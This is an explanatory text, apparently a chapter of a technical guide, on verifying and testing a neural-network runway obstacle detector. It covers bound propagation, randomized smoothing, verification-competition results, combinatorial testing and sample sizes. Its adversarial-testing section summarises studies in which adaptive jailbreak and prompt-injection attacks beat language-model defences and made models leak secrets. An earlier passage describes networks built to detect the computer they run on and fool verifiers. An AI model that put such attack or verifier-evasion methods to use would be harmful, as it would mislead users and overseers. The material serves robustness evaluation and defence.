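Excluding extreme fog is reasonable, because a car can refuse to drive in it. Excluding children would be indefensible, but logically it would repair the relation equally well, so a person with the authority to accept the risk has to approve each change and record the reason. Testers also need fresh data after a limit has moved, because results will always pass a limit that developers chose to fit them.

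Research on car makers and their suppliers suggests that without such control, written requirements stop matching what the software does and untested updates build up. For *Requirements Debt in AI-Enabled Perception Systems Development*, Saeeda and Abraham (2026) interviewed 13 practitioners and 3 researchers about camera and sensor software for vehicles. The interviewees described requirements that shifted constantly as models, sensors and regulations changed. The problems arose where teams didn't document, validate and trace these changes. Sixteen interviews can't show how often this happens or how much harm it does, but they support the objectors' view that requirements will change whatever the plan. They also suggest that much of the damage comes from unrecorded changes.

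For the runway detector, the limit of one collision per million landings should change only if the operator and the regulator agree. The limit of 1 miss in 1,000 depends on other figures and can change with them. If a year of flights shows obstacles in one landing in 1,000, twice as often as the records suggested, the engineers have to tighten the detector's limit to 1 miss in 2,000. If they add a radar that catches some of the obstacles the camera misses, they may be able to relax it.

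## Proving robustness mathematically

Tests can check the runway detector's robustness requirement only on a sample of landings. Formal verification can prove mathematically that the requirement holds for every input in a stated set, including images no camera has taken. The set must have an exact mathematical definition, and most research has used a very simple set, which contains all images within a small distance of a given image.

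### Local robustness

A classifier F is locally robust at an input x, with radius ε (epsilon), if:

F(x′) = F(x) for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε

Here ‖x′ − x‖ is the distance between the two inputs. The definition only requires the answer to stay the same, so a detector that always reports a clear runway is locally robust at every input. Researchers therefore usually report certified robust accuracy, which *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) defines as the share of inputs that a model classifies correctly and for which its answer provably stays the same within the radius.

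Interest in this property came from adversarial examples, images altered so slightly that people see no difference but a classifier changes its answer. Attack programs search for such images, but a failed search doesn't prove that none exist. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) notes that stronger attacks have broken many defences that once seemed to work.

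Two measures of distance are common. The L∞ ("L-infinity") distance is the largest change to any single pixel value. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1 with 255 steps, an L∞ radius of 1/255 lets every pixel become one level lighter or darker. The L2 distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so an attacker can concentrate the change or spread it out. Cohen and colleagues calculate that an L2 radius of 1 could change one pixel by 255 levels, 100 pixels by 25 levels, or 1,000 pixels by 8. L∞ is more natural for faint noise across a whole image, and L2 for a change that may be strong in a few places.

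### Bounding a small network

Suppose a toy version of the runway detector sees only two pixels, with brightnesses x<sub>1</sub> and x<sub>2</sub>. It reports an obstacle whenever y is positive, where:

y = ReLU(x<sub>1</sub> + x<sub>2</sub>) − ReLU(x<sub>1</sub> − x<sub>2</sub>)

ReLU, a standard building block of neural networks, leaves a positive number unchanged and replaces a negative number with 0. In the test image both pixels have the value 0.5, so y is 1 and the detector correctly reports an obstacle. Could it miss the obstacle if each pixel changed by up to 0.1?

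The simplest method, interval arithmetic, computes the range of each quantity in turn. Both pixels lie between 0.4 and 0.6, so x<sub>1</sub> + x<sub>2</sub> lies between 0.8 and 1.2, and x<sub>1</sub> − x<sub>2</sub> lies between −0.2 and 0.2. The second ReLU raises the lower end of its input's range from −0.2 to 0. y is the first term minus the second, so it lies between 0.6 and 1.2. Since y is always positive, the detector cannot miss the obstacle at this radius.

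At a radius of 0.3, the same steps put y between −0.2 and 1.6, a range too wide to prove robustness. The true minimum is 0.4. Interval arithmetic gets −0.2 by combining the smallest possible first term, which requires x<sub>1</sub> to be 0.2, with the largest possible second term, which requires x<sub>1</sub> to be 0.8, although x<sub>1</sub> can't have both values at once.

Linear bound propagation avoids some of this error by tracking how each quantity depends on the pixels. The input to the second ReLU lies between −0.6 and 0.6, and over that range its output never rises above the line 0.5(x<sub>1</sub> − x<sub>2</sub>) + 0.3. Replacing the ReLU with that line shows that y is at least 0.5x<sub>1</sub> + 1.5x<sub>2</sub> − 0.3. This expression is smallest when both pixels are at 0.2, where it equals 0.1, so y is positive for all allowed pixel values.

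A verifier can find the exact minimum by splitting the problem according to the sign of x<sub>1</sub> − x<sub>2</sub>. If the difference is positive or zero, the second ReLU leaves it unchanged, x<sub>1</sub> cancels out, and y = 2x<sub>2</sub>, which is at least 0.4. If the difference is negative, the second ReLU gives 0 and y = x<sub>1</sub> + x<sub>2</sub>, which is also at least 0.4.

| Method | Lower bound on y at radius r | At r = 0.1 | At r = 0.3 | Proves y positive for radii below |
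|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic | 1 − 4r | 0.6 | −0.2 | 0.25 |
| Linear bounds | 1 − 3r | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.33 |
| Linear bounds with splitting | 1 − 2r | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

All three methods are sound, meaning they never prove anything false. Only the one with splitting is complete, meaning that, given enough time, it either proves a requirement or finds a counterexample. For instance, if the requirement were that y stay above 0.5 at a radius of 0.3, splitting would find the image with both pixels at 0.2, where y is only 0.4.

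Splitting takes a lot of computation because every ReLU that could be active or inactive doubles the number of cases. With 300 such ReLUs there are 2<sup>300</sup> cases, a number 91 digits long. *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (2018) identifies this exponential growth as the limit on exact methods. Branch and bound usually avoids most of the cases. The verifier quickly computes bounds for the whole set, splits it only if they are inconclusive, and discards each part as soon as its bounds prove the property.

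### Rules for collision avoidance

The same methods can prove rules that don't involve a test image or a distance. The best-known example comes from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for uncrewed aircraft whose prototype uses 45 small neural networks. Each network takes five numbers describing an encounter between two aircraft and scores five possible turn advisories. A typical rule is that the network must not advise that there is no conflict when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching.

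*Reluplex* (2017) presented a solver that could check these networks, which were about ten times larger than any that earlier methods could analyse. Some of the original checks never finished, and the rest took anywhere from seconds to days. Researchers now test ten rules, four on all 45 networks and six on one network each, which makes 186 checks. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that three tools each completed all 186 within the limit of 116 seconds per check. The rule held in 139 cases, and the tools found a counterexample in the other 47.

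Each counterexample gives engineers an exact situation in which a network breaks a rule, so they can retrain the network or override it there. A counterexample doesn't necessarily mean the aircraft would collide, because the network issues new advisories as the situation changes.

ACAS Xu suits formal verification because its inputs have physical meanings. Engineers can define "straight ahead" as limits on an angle, but they have no similar way to define a crate in an image. Another aviation example in the competition, from Collins Aerospace, has the same advantage. Its networks use sensor readings to predict how long an aircraft component will last. Some rules require the prediction to stay within an expected range when the readings are within given ranges, and others require it to move in the right direction as a reading changes. Seven tools settled all 62 checks.

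### Randomized smoothing

In 2019, exact methods could not handle networks large enough to classify realistic photographs. Cohen and colleagues instead changed the classifier. Their smoothed classifier makes many copies of an image, adds random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel, runs an ordinary network on all the copies, and returns the most common answer. A small change to the image hardly affects the collection of noisy copies, so it can't much change how often the network gives each answer.

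They proved exactly how much change the vote can withstand. Let p be a lower bound on the probability that the network gives the majority answer for a noisy copy. If p is above one half, the smoothed answer stays the same within an L2 radius of:

R = σ · Φ<sup>−1</sup>(p)

Φ<sup>−1</sup> is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. For example, Φ<sup>−1</sup>(0.99) is about 2.33 because 99% of a bell curve lies below the point 2.33 standard deviations above its mean. If σ is 0.5 and p is 0.99, the certified radius is about 1.16.

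The proof is based on the least robust network consistent with p, which separates the two answers with a flat boundary at right angles to the direction in which the image changes. If the image moves a distance d towards that boundary, the probability of the majority answer falls to Φ(Φ<sup>−1</sup>(p) − d/σ), which stays above one half until d reaches R.

Nobody can calculate the probability exactly for a neural network, so testers estimate it from samples and accept a small chance, often 0.1%, that the certificate is wrong. The number of samples also limits the radius. If 10,000 noisy copies all get the same answer, testers can conclude with 99.9% confidence only that p is at least 0.9993, so the radius they certify cannot exceed 3.2σ.

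Cohen and colleagues tested the method on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. They certified 49% of the images at a radius of 0.5 and 12% at a radius of 3, when no other certified defence had been shown to work on ImageNet. Much of the later improvement came from removing the noise from the copies before classifying them. In *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) did this with an existing image-generating model and certified 71% at a radius of 0.5, without training anything new.

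In *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025) then trained the classifier on cases where the noise removal had gone badly wrong, and certified 74% of 100 ImageNet photographs. With a sample that small, the sampling error is about nine points either way, so it isn't clear that 74% is an improvement on the earlier 71%.

Smoothing is also slow. According to *RRISE* (2026), the original method used up to 100,000 noisy copies per image. Certifying 50,000 images this way would take more than 1,500 hours on a graphics processor, or nearly two minutes each. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports certification almost ten times as fast. Its method calculates the effect of the noise on a linear approximation of the network, so the certificate presumably depends on how accurate that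 approximation is.

A different approach avoids sampling by limiting how fast the network's output can change. In the two-pixel detector, y changes by at most twice the L2 distance the image moves. Since y is 1 at the test image, no change to the image smaller than 0.5 can make y negative. The maximum rate of change, here 2, is the network's Lipschitz constant. Engineers can bound it by multiplying the layers' constants, but for most networks the result is far too high to be useful.

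Hu, Hu and Fredrikson's LipNeXt architecture keeps this bound tight by using layers that preserve distances. Most earlier networks of this kind had at most 32 million parameters, but LipNeXt works with one to two billion. It raised certified accuracy on ImageNet by up to eight percentage points over earlier Lipschitz methods at a radius of 1. However, developers have to build and train the network this way from the start, so they can't use the method to certify a detector they already have.

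Smoothing works with existing networks, but it seems a poor fit for the runway detector. The detector would have to classify many noisy copies of every image during the aircraft's approach. Noise with a σ of 0.5, half the full range of brightness, would probably also hide a 30-centimetre object that fills only a few pixels.

### What current tools can prove

The 2026 competition is the best evidence of what verifiers can do without changing the network. It compared 13 tools on networks with between about a hundred and 138 million parameters. Each task combined a network, a property and a time limit. The winner was α,β-CROWN, which runs linear bound propagation with branch and bound on a graphics processor. In the main track it settled 3,164 of 3,373 tasks, or 94%, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The table shows its results on some of the benchmarks.

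| Benchmark | Parameters | Proofs | Counterexamples | Unsettled or wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu rules | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Small photographs, 100 categories | 2.5–3.8 million | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| VGG-16, a large image classifier | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |

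The number of parameters isn't the only thing that makes a network hard to verify. The vision transformers are tiny by current standards, but they contain operations that are harder to bound than ReLU. The tasks for VGG-16 ranged from changing a single pixel to changing all of them.

The 94% also doesn't measure how robust the networks are, because a counterexample counts as a success and the designers of several benchmarks had removed the easy tasks. A tool called SuperSimple, which looks for counterexamples and then tries linear bounds without splitting, settled 46% of the tasks.

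Networks trained to be easy to verify tend to be less accurate. One benchmark network for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, classifies 57% of the test images correctly, but α,β-CROWN could prove it robust at an L∞ radius of 8/255 on only 35%. Obstacle detection should be easier because it has only two possible answers, but these figures are far from one miss in 1,000.

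Verifiers can also have bugs. Ladner and colleagues recorded at least one incorrect result or missing counterexample for eight of the 13 tools. Agate, an unfinished tool, had 955 such errors because of a late bug in its counterexample-handling code. NeuralSAT, which finished fourth in the main track, had 94. The winner had one, on a benchmark with deliberately hidden counterexamples. Vibecheck, although written in two months by the AI coding agent Claude Code, had none and came second with 3,108 tasks settled.

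False proofs are harder to catch than false counterexamples. Anyone can check a reported counterexample by running the network on it. But the organisers usually don't know the right answer in advance, so they accept a proof unless another tool finds a valid counterexample. On the vision transformers, a tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 tasks, 77 more than the winner, and received full marks. The designers had already removed the images with easily found counterexamples, and ACT had ten incorrect results on other benchmarks. Its 200 proofs may be correct, but the competition provides little evidence that they are. The organisers eventually want to require tools to output proofs that others can check.

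Even a correct proof may not hold for the network as it runs, because computers round each result and the final answer can depend on the precision and order of the operations. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) built networks that detect such details of the computer they run on and change their behaviour in response. These networks misled every verifier the researchers tested. An honest supplier's detector is very unlikely to behave this way, but a buyer who suspects sabotage shouldn't rely on a proof that ignores the flight computer's arithmetic.

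### Fog, night and unfamiliar objects

A proof covers only the property as written, and a small pixel distance poorly describes what happens at an airfield. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common size for ImageNet classifiers, contains 150,528 values. If haze brightened each value by one level out of 255, the L2 distance would be about 1.5, three times the radius of 0.5 at which smoothing certified 74% of images. Real fog changes an image far more than this radius allows.

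Increasing the radius doesn't solve the problem. *Testing Between the Test Cases* (Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher, 2026) explains that a set large enough to contain a night-time version of an image also contains images that no camera could produce. A good detector may fail on some of those, and engineers would learn little from the failure about how the detector performs at night.

New types of obstacle are a harder problem. A proof that covers every image close to 5,000 photographs of crates provides no evidence about crashed drones, because an image of a drone isn't close to any of those photographs. Certifying each new image in flight wouldn't help either, because it would show only that the detector's answer is stable, and that answer could still be wrong.

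For weather and lighting, researchers have replaced pixel distance with a description of the physical change, often called a semantic perturbation. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) notes that simple equations often can't describe changes such as weather. It proposes placing a second neural network, which generates altered images, in front of the classifier and verifying the two together. Verification then has to cover only the few numbers that control the alteration. The guarantee depends on the quality of the image generator, because the proof doesn't cover conditions the generator never produces, such as wet concrete.

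Ghalan and colleagues use a simpler method for networks that steer a simulated car. At each position on a road, they render one image in clear conditions and another in fog, at night or in low sun. They then blend the two:

x(s) = x<sub>clear</sub> + s · (x<sub>condition</sub> − x<sub>clear</sub>), with s between 0 and 1

The only unknown is the strength s, so bound propagation can cover every strength at once. The researchers also need to know how much steering error is safe. The car has 0.67 metres to spare on each side of its lane, and a simple model of its motion converts this margin into a sustained steering error of about 0.8 degrees. That limit depends on how long an error lasts before the car corrects it, a time the researchers fitted to a simulated highway and reused on a second road.

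The method identified conditions in which a network trained only on clear images would fail, without more driving in the simulator. Testers who checked only the rendered conditions would also have passed a network whose worst steering came at an intermediate strength. On the second road, the calculation covered 133 positions in minutes, and the researchers point out that ten strengths at each position would make 10<sup>133</sup> combinations to drive. This comparison exaggerates the advantage because the network steers from one image at a time. Testers could run it on ten stored blends for each position with only 1,330 evaluations. The main benefit of the proof is that it also covers every strength between those ten.

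The main weakness is that a blend of a clear image and a foggy one may not look like light fog. The researchers first tried a standard fog equation, which reproduced the simulator's foggy images fairly well, but the steering network reacted to it much more strongly than to the simulator's own fog. The blends match the simulator when the image is fully clear or fully foggy, but nobody has shown that the simulator or the blends match a real road.

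Low sun fits this method best of the changes in the runway detector's robustness requirement. Ghalan and colleagues gave up on light rain because the simulator draws rain with a random element that a blend of two images can't represent.

### Proving the surrounding system

Engineers can also check whether the whole system stays safe, rather than whether one answer stays the same. Several benchmarks in the 2026 competition combine a neural network with a model of the machine it controls. One tests whether a small drone remains stable under the network's control. Two tools settled all 80 of its tasks, with 68 proofs and 12 counterexamples. The model of the drone's motion is also a neural network, which approximates the real equations, so the proofs apply to the real drone only to the extent that the approximation is accurate.

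For the runway detector, engineers could try to prove that the aircraft aborts in time whenever a report arrives early enough, for every permitted speed, weight and wind. The proof would require a model of the aircraft's motion but no mathematical description of obstacles. It would give the detector's developers an exact deadline for each report and rule out some accidents, including those in which the detector works but the aircraft responds too slowly. Engineers would still have to assume that the report arrives early enough, which they can check for real obstacles in real weather only by testing.

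## Testing robustness against changed conditions and attack

Tests can use real weather and obstacles, which proofs can't yet describe, but tests cover only the cases someone tries. Testers can choose those cases by making conditions worse step by step, combining conditions systematically, making changes whose correct effect they already know, or searching for failures.

### Making conditions worse step by step

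The simplest robustness test needs labelled images, a type of change such as blur or fog, and a scale of severity. Testers apply each level of the change to every image and count how often the model is still right. They then plot accuracy against severity.

For fog, a standard physical model mixes the light from each object with the grey of the haze. The share of an object's contrast that remains, t, depends on its distance d and the visibility V:

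t = 0.05<sup>d/V</sup>

Visibility is commonly defined as the distance at which 5% of an object's contrast remains. By this definition, a crate one kilometre away keeps 55% of its contrast when visibility is five kilometres, 22% when visibility is two kilometres and 5% when it is one. Testers could add fog to clear runway images in these steps, continuing a little past the five-kilometre limit of the runway detector's operating domain, to see whether the detector's performance declines gradually or collapses.

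Many vision systems are never tested in bad weather. According to *Evaluating the Robustness of Anti-UAV Detection under Controlled Fog Degradation* (2026), developers build and evaluate most drone-detection systems under clear conditions. The runway images in *LARD 2.0* also show only good weather, because some of the programs that generated them can't simulate anything else.

*LARD 2.0* measures the effect of changing the source of the images. Its researchers trained models to find runways in images from two flight simulators and three collections of satellite imagery. A model trained only on images from the simulator X-Plane did well on X-Plane images and poorly on the other four sources, so testers who used only X-Plane would have badly overestimated it. Training on all five sources gave the best average performance. However, none of the five is a camera on an aircraft, so even the best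 model's score may not carry over to flight.

The same experiments show how a scoring rule can make an improvement look like a loss. One model was trained only on runways seen from within the specified approach path, and another was also trained on views from slightly outside it. The second model found 95% of the 8,178 runways just outside the path, compared with 57% for the first. But on runways inside the path, the second model scored 0.87, compared with 0.97 for the first, on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both misses and false reports. Its score was lower because the rule counted each of that model's correct detections outside the path as a false report. When those detections weren't penalised, both models scored about 0.97.

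A severity scale based only on how much of the lens is dirty can also miss the effect of the dirt's shape and position. Dirt over 5% of the lens may do little harm as scattered specks, but a single smear of the same area could hide the whole touchdown zone. Testers of the runway detector would have to vary the shape and position of the dirt, and put real dirt on some lenses to check that simulated dirt has the same effect.

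### Covering combinations of conditions

Real conditions rarely change one at a time. In *TestifAI*, Arif, Hartung and colleagues (2026) applied up to four changes at once to the inputs of four vision models and one language model. Accuracy fell further, and varied more, as they combined more changes. Because changes often interact, testers cannot reliably predict the combined accuracy by multiplying the accuracies under each change. For a model that is right 90% of the time under one change, 80% under another and 70% under a third, multiplying gives about 50% under all three, which assumes the changes act independently. The researchers instead trained a second model to predict the accuracy under three changes from tests of one or two.

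Over 90% of the method's predictions were within ten percentage points of the measured accuracy, although it had learned from about 90 of the 216 combinations. It needed roughly 60% to 80% fewer runs of the tested model than exhaustive testing. A ten-point error is 100 times a limit of one miss in 1,000, so predictions like these can help testers decide where to look but can't show that the runway detector meets its requirement.

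Combinatorial testing instead guarantees that testers try every small combination of conditions. Suppose there are three conditions that can each be present or absent: rain, low sun and a dirty lens. They can combine in eight ways, but four landings are enough to cover every pair of settings:

- no rain, high sun, clean lens
- rain, low sun, clean lens
- rain, high sun, dirty lens
- no rain, low sun, dirty lens

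These landings never try rain, low sun and a dirty lens together, so they could miss a failure that needs all three.

A realistic plan has more factors, and each should correspond to something that happens in flight. For example, *Robust Validation to Geometric Perturbations for Autonomous Pose Estimation* (2026) tests landing software with a tilted camera because aircraft bank and meet turbulence, and with altered contrast because of cloud and glare. The runway detector's factors might be:

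| Factor | Settings | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Visibility | 5 km, 10 km, over 20 km | 3 |
| Rain | None, drizzle, light rain | 3 |
| Pattern on the object | Plain, camouflage, misleading | 3 |
| Sun | High, low ahead, low behind, hidden by cloud | 4 |
| Runway surface | Dry asphalt, wet asphalt, dry concrete, wet concrete | 4 |
| Dirt on the lens | None, 1%, 3%, 5% | 4 |
| Object length | 30–50 cm, 50 cm–1 m, 1–2 m, over 2 m | 4 |
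| Object type | Crate, animal, vehicle, tool, crashed drone | 5 |
| Object position | Near end, touchdown zone, middle, left edge, right edge | 5 |

These settings can combine in 3<sup>3</sup> × 4<sup>4</sup> × 5<sup>2</sup> = 172,800 ways. But there are only 542 pairs of settings, and each landing covers 36 of them at once. NIST's *Practical Combinatorial Testing*, a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, works out the number of tests for a smartphone app that has nine options with the same numbers of settings. Its figures therefore apply to the runway detector too:

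| Combinations covered | Test landings | Time at ten landings a day |
|---|---|---|
| Every pair | 29 | 3 days |
| Every set of three | 137 | 2 weeks |
| Every set of four | 625 | 9 weeks |
| Every set of six | 9,168 | 2.5 years |
| Everything | 172,800 | 47 years |

Some combinations are impossible, such as a vehicle 40 centimetres long. Testers can't just delete a landing that includes such a combination, because it may be the only one that covers some other pair. NIST recommends giving the software that generates the plan a list of impossible combinations, so it can rearrange the rest. This may slightly change the number of landings.

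The case for testing pairs of settings comes from NIST's studies of failures in conventional software. In one NASA system, 67% of the failures depended on only one setting, and 93% on at most two. No failure in the systems studied depended on more than six. But NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* warns that testing pairs alone is not enough. The 29 landings for the runway detector would cover at most half of the 4,874 possible sets of three settings.

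It isn't clear that this pattern holds for neural networks, which don't contain explicit rules about pairs of conditions. Their failures are also less consistent. A conventional bug usually appears whenever its conditions occur, but low sun on wet concrete might raise the detector's miss rate to only 20%. One landing in those conditions would then have an 80% chance of not revealing the problem. Testers would need many landings, or many simulated images, for each line of the plan.

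The guarantee also depends on how testers define the factors, as *M³-Test* (2026) points out. If they merged visibility, rain and sun into one "weather" factor with 36 settings, covering every pair would take at least 180 landings, but the tests would include each type of object in every combination of those three conditions. In *Combinatorial Testing Metrics for Machine Learning*, Lanus, Freeman and colleagues (2021) apply the idea to data, comparing the combinations in two datasets to help predict how well a model trained on one will perform on the other. For the runway detector, a similar comparison could identify pairs of conditions that occur in flight but are absent from the training images.

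Good coverage doesn't guarantee that testers find the failures. *M³-Test* cites evidence that tests which activate more of a network's neurons, a popular measure of coverage, don't necessarily find more defects. *TESTNAV* (2026) therefore searches directly for combinations that cause large errors while changing the image as little as possible. A person still has to look at the results, because Arif and colleagues found that an automatic measure of realism could give the same score to an image people could identify and one they couldn't.

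### Testing without knowing the right answer

The tests so far need labelled images, but an operator may have millions of images from routine flights that nobody has labelled. Metamorphic testing uses them by checking whether a known change to the input has the right effect on the output. Valle, Segura and colleagues (2026), in *Metamorphic Testing of Vision-Language Action-Enabled Robots*, give the example of a program that looks for lesions in a medical image I. If testers extend the image with a separate region to make I′, the program should still find everything it found before:

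detect(I) ⊆ detect(I′)

Nobody needs to know how many lesions there are. For the runway detector, testers could check that:

- the report stays the same when they mirror the image or darken it slightly
- the report stays the same when they add a truck on a nearby taxiway
- the detector reports an obstacle when they paste a crate onto the runway
- that report disappears when they remove the crate again.

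*Metamorphic Testing for Object Detection Systems* (2019) automated the pasting, including which object to paste and where. *Generating Realistic Test Scenes for V2X Communication Systems* (2025) inserts and deletes objects in laser scans that cars share with each other.

The test produces a list of violations rather than a failure rate. If mirroring an image changes the report from "obstacle" to "clear", one of the two reports must be wrong, but the test doesn't show which. If the report stays the same, it may be wrong both times. For example, a detector that always reports a clear runway passes every check except those that paste a crate into the image. A sharp outline or missing shadow may also make pasted objects easier to detect than real ones.

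Testers also have to decide how much the output may vary. Valle and colleagues ran 9,320 pairs of tests on five models that control simulated robots. A robot may follow slightly different paths even when nothing relevant has changed, so the researchers compared three limits on the difference. Stricter limits catch more real failures but also flag more harmless variation. The researchers recommend combining metamorphic tests with ordinary checks of whether the robot completed its task, since each finds failures that the other misses. For the runway detector, the safety requirement provides the limit. The detector may report a crate later when the image is darkened, as long as the aircraft still has time to abort.

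### Searching for failures

In an adversarial test, the tester acts as an attacker. The test plan specifies what the attacker may change, what they know about the system, and how much time and computing power they have. The tester then searches for inputs that make the system fail. Each input they find demonstrates a definite failure that developers can study.

Adversarial testing is the counterpart of the proofs in the previous section. If true robust accuracy is the share of cases in which the system is right and no permitted attack can change that, then:

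proved accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under the attacks tried

A passed test gives only an upper bound on robustness, which a better attack can lower at any time. The bound is especially weak when testers use a fixed list of attacks, because the list doesn't adapt to the defence. *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026) explains that an attacker who sees how a defence responds can learn where it is weak and revise the next attempt.

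In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 language model defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. In a jailbreak, users try to get a model to break its developer's rules. In a prompt injection, someone hides instructions in material that the model reads, such as an email, to turn it against its user. For most of the defences, the originally reported attack success rate was near zero. When the researchers adapted their attacks to each defence, the attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

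Two of the defences tried to keep the model's attention on the user's request. They were tested on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which AI agents encounter hostile text while carrying out tasks. The benchmark's fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time, but an automated attacker that adapted succeeded more than 95% of the time. Participants in a competition of over 500 people also found 265 successful attacks on one defence and 178 on the other.

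These figures show that the defences can fail, but not how much effort a typical attacker would need. Nasr and colleagues deliberately gave their attacks large amounts of computing power and, in some tests, full access to the model. They argue that a defence shouldn't count as secure if a cluster of ordinary graphics processors can break it in a day. That standard is sensible for software that thousands of people can attack from home, but it may be too strict where each attempt is expensive or likely to get the attacker caught.

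*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an automated attacker that adapted over hundreds of rounds and made more than 20,000 attacks on nine arrangements of defences to extract secrets. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. With their default safety settings on, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 (all since superseded) leaked every secret, the first two within ten rounds. The only defence that did not fail used ordinary code to check each response before the user received it, and it allowed no leaks in 15,000 attacks.

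If future attacks resembled those 15,000, testers could be 95% confident that fewer than about 1 in 5,000 would succeed. But a new attacker may try something quite different, so the calculation doesn't apply to attackers in general. This kind of filter can easily search for a known password, but it is much harder to write a rule that recognises every harmful action an agent might take.

The most obvious way to fool the runway detector is to put a misleading pattern on an object. Testers could search for such patterns on a computer, then print the best ones and photograph them on a real runway, since a pattern that works in a stored image may fail as the distance and light change. During the search, they should assume that the attacker has a copy of the detector unless there is good reason to think that nobody could get one. Testers also need to consider an attacker who wants to close the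 airfield. A pattern that made the detector report "view unusable" on every approach would not breach the robustness requirement, but it would stop all deliveries.

The test report should state who carried out the search, what they knew, how long they spent and which version of the detector they attacked. Without these details, readers cannot judge how much confidence a pass justifies or when the result has gone out of date. The British card *Measuring Robustness* advises teams to reassess robustness regularly as systems and threats change.

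### Whether better scores mean better reliability

CSET's *Why Improving AI Reliability Metrics May Not Lead to Reliability* questions whether higher scores on such tests make a system more dependable. CSET is the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University. The article summarises work at Stanford University that Corso, Karamadian and colleagues (2023), in *A Holistic Assessment of the Reliability of Machine Learning Systems*, describe in full. They measured five properties of more than 500 image models:

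- accuracy on data like the training data
- accuracy on somewhat different data
- accuracy under attack
- how well the model's confidence matches its accuracy
- how well it recognises inputs that it wasn't built for.

The models classified animal species, cancer images and land use. Almost every change to the training improved only one of the five properties, and the scores were largely independent of each other. CSET concludes that unmeasured properties, including performance in real use, might not improve either. The one notable exception was starting from a model already trained on a large, general dataset, which raised the combined score by more than 10%, with a small loss of accuracy on familiar data.

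The evidence comes from three classification tasks and models from 2023 or earlier, so it may not describe current systems. However, research on AI agents has found a similar gap. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) reports that reliability improved much less than accuracy over 24 months of model releases. According to the study's findings page at Princeton University, agents' confidence now matches their average success rate more closely, but agents haven't consistently become better at identifying which tasks they will fail. For example, if an agent succeeds at 70% of its tasks and reports 70% confidence in every one, its confidence matches its success rate but doesn't help users decide which results to check.

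Corso and colleagues average their five scores into one, which makes the problem worse because a model can score well overall despite doing badly on one property. A model with 0.99, 0.95, 0.90 and 0.90 on four properties but only 0.21 under attack would average 0.79, the same as a model with 0.79 on everything. The European Defence Agency's trustworthiness annex adopts the five properties as its measures of reliability and cites CSET's article, but sets no minimum score for any property.

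An average can also rise while performance falls in the conditions that matter. Suppose developers test the runway detector under ten changed conditions and it averages 90%. They retrain it on blurred images, which raises its score for blur from 60% to 95% but lowers the one for low sun from 95% to 90%. The average rises to 93%, but the detector is worse for an operator who often lands at dusk.

CSET's argument is convincing against using one score as evidence about another. It is much weaker against a requirement that sets a separate limit for each condition. If w<sub>i</sub> is the share of landings in condition i, and p<sub>i</sub> is the failure rate in that condition, then:

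overall failure rate = w<sub>1</sub>p<sub>1</sub> + w<sub>2</sub>p<sub>2</sub> + … + w<sub>n</sub>p<sub>n</sub> ≤ the largest p<sub>i</sub>

The overall failure rate can't exceed the rate in the worst condition, however often each condition occurs and whether or not the scores are related. If the runway detector fails in at most 1 in 1,000 landings with an obstacle in each of four conditions (light rain, low sun, a dirty lens and a misleading pattern), it also fails in at most 1 in 1,000 of any mix of such landings over a year.

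This bound applies only to the conditions that the tests represent. The "low sun" landings have to include the sun angles that pilots meet, and a pass against last year's misleading patterns doesn't limit the failure rate against new ones. Four results at 95% confidence also leave up to a 20% chance that at least one is wrong, so each test needs a higher confidence level if the operator wants 95% for all four together. The bound also doesn't cover landings with low sun and a dirty lens at the same time, a separate condition that needs its own limit and tests.

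## How much testing supports a reliability claim

A runway detector must detect about 3,000 obstacles without a miss before testers can claim with 95% confidence that it misses at most 1 in 1,000. If one routine landing in 2,000 has an obstacle, reaching that number would take about six million landings, so testers have to stage landings with obstacles they put out themselves.

### The zero-failure rule

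Suppose the detector misses an obstacle with probability p on each staged landing, and the result of one landing doesn't affect the next. The chance of n landings without a miss is then (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. Testers want a clean run to be unlikely if the detector is worse than its limit. For a confidence level C, they require:

(1 − p)<sup>n</sup> ≤ 1 − C

Taking logarithms gives the number of clean landings they need:

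n ≥ ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p)

With p = 0.001 and C = 0.95, n is 2,995. At 95% confidence and for small p, n is close to 3/p. Raising the confidence to 99% increases n to only 4,603 landings, while tightening the limit to 1 miss in 10,000 at 95% confidence increases it to about 30,000.

Many good detectors would fail this test, because a single miss ends it. Testers can allow a miss or two if they also plan more landings:

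| Misses allowed | Landings needed | Chance of passing if the true miss rate is 1 in 2,000 | Chance of passing if it is 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,995 | 22% | 74% |
| 1 | About 4,740 | 31% | 92% |
| 2 | About 6,290 | 39% | 97% |

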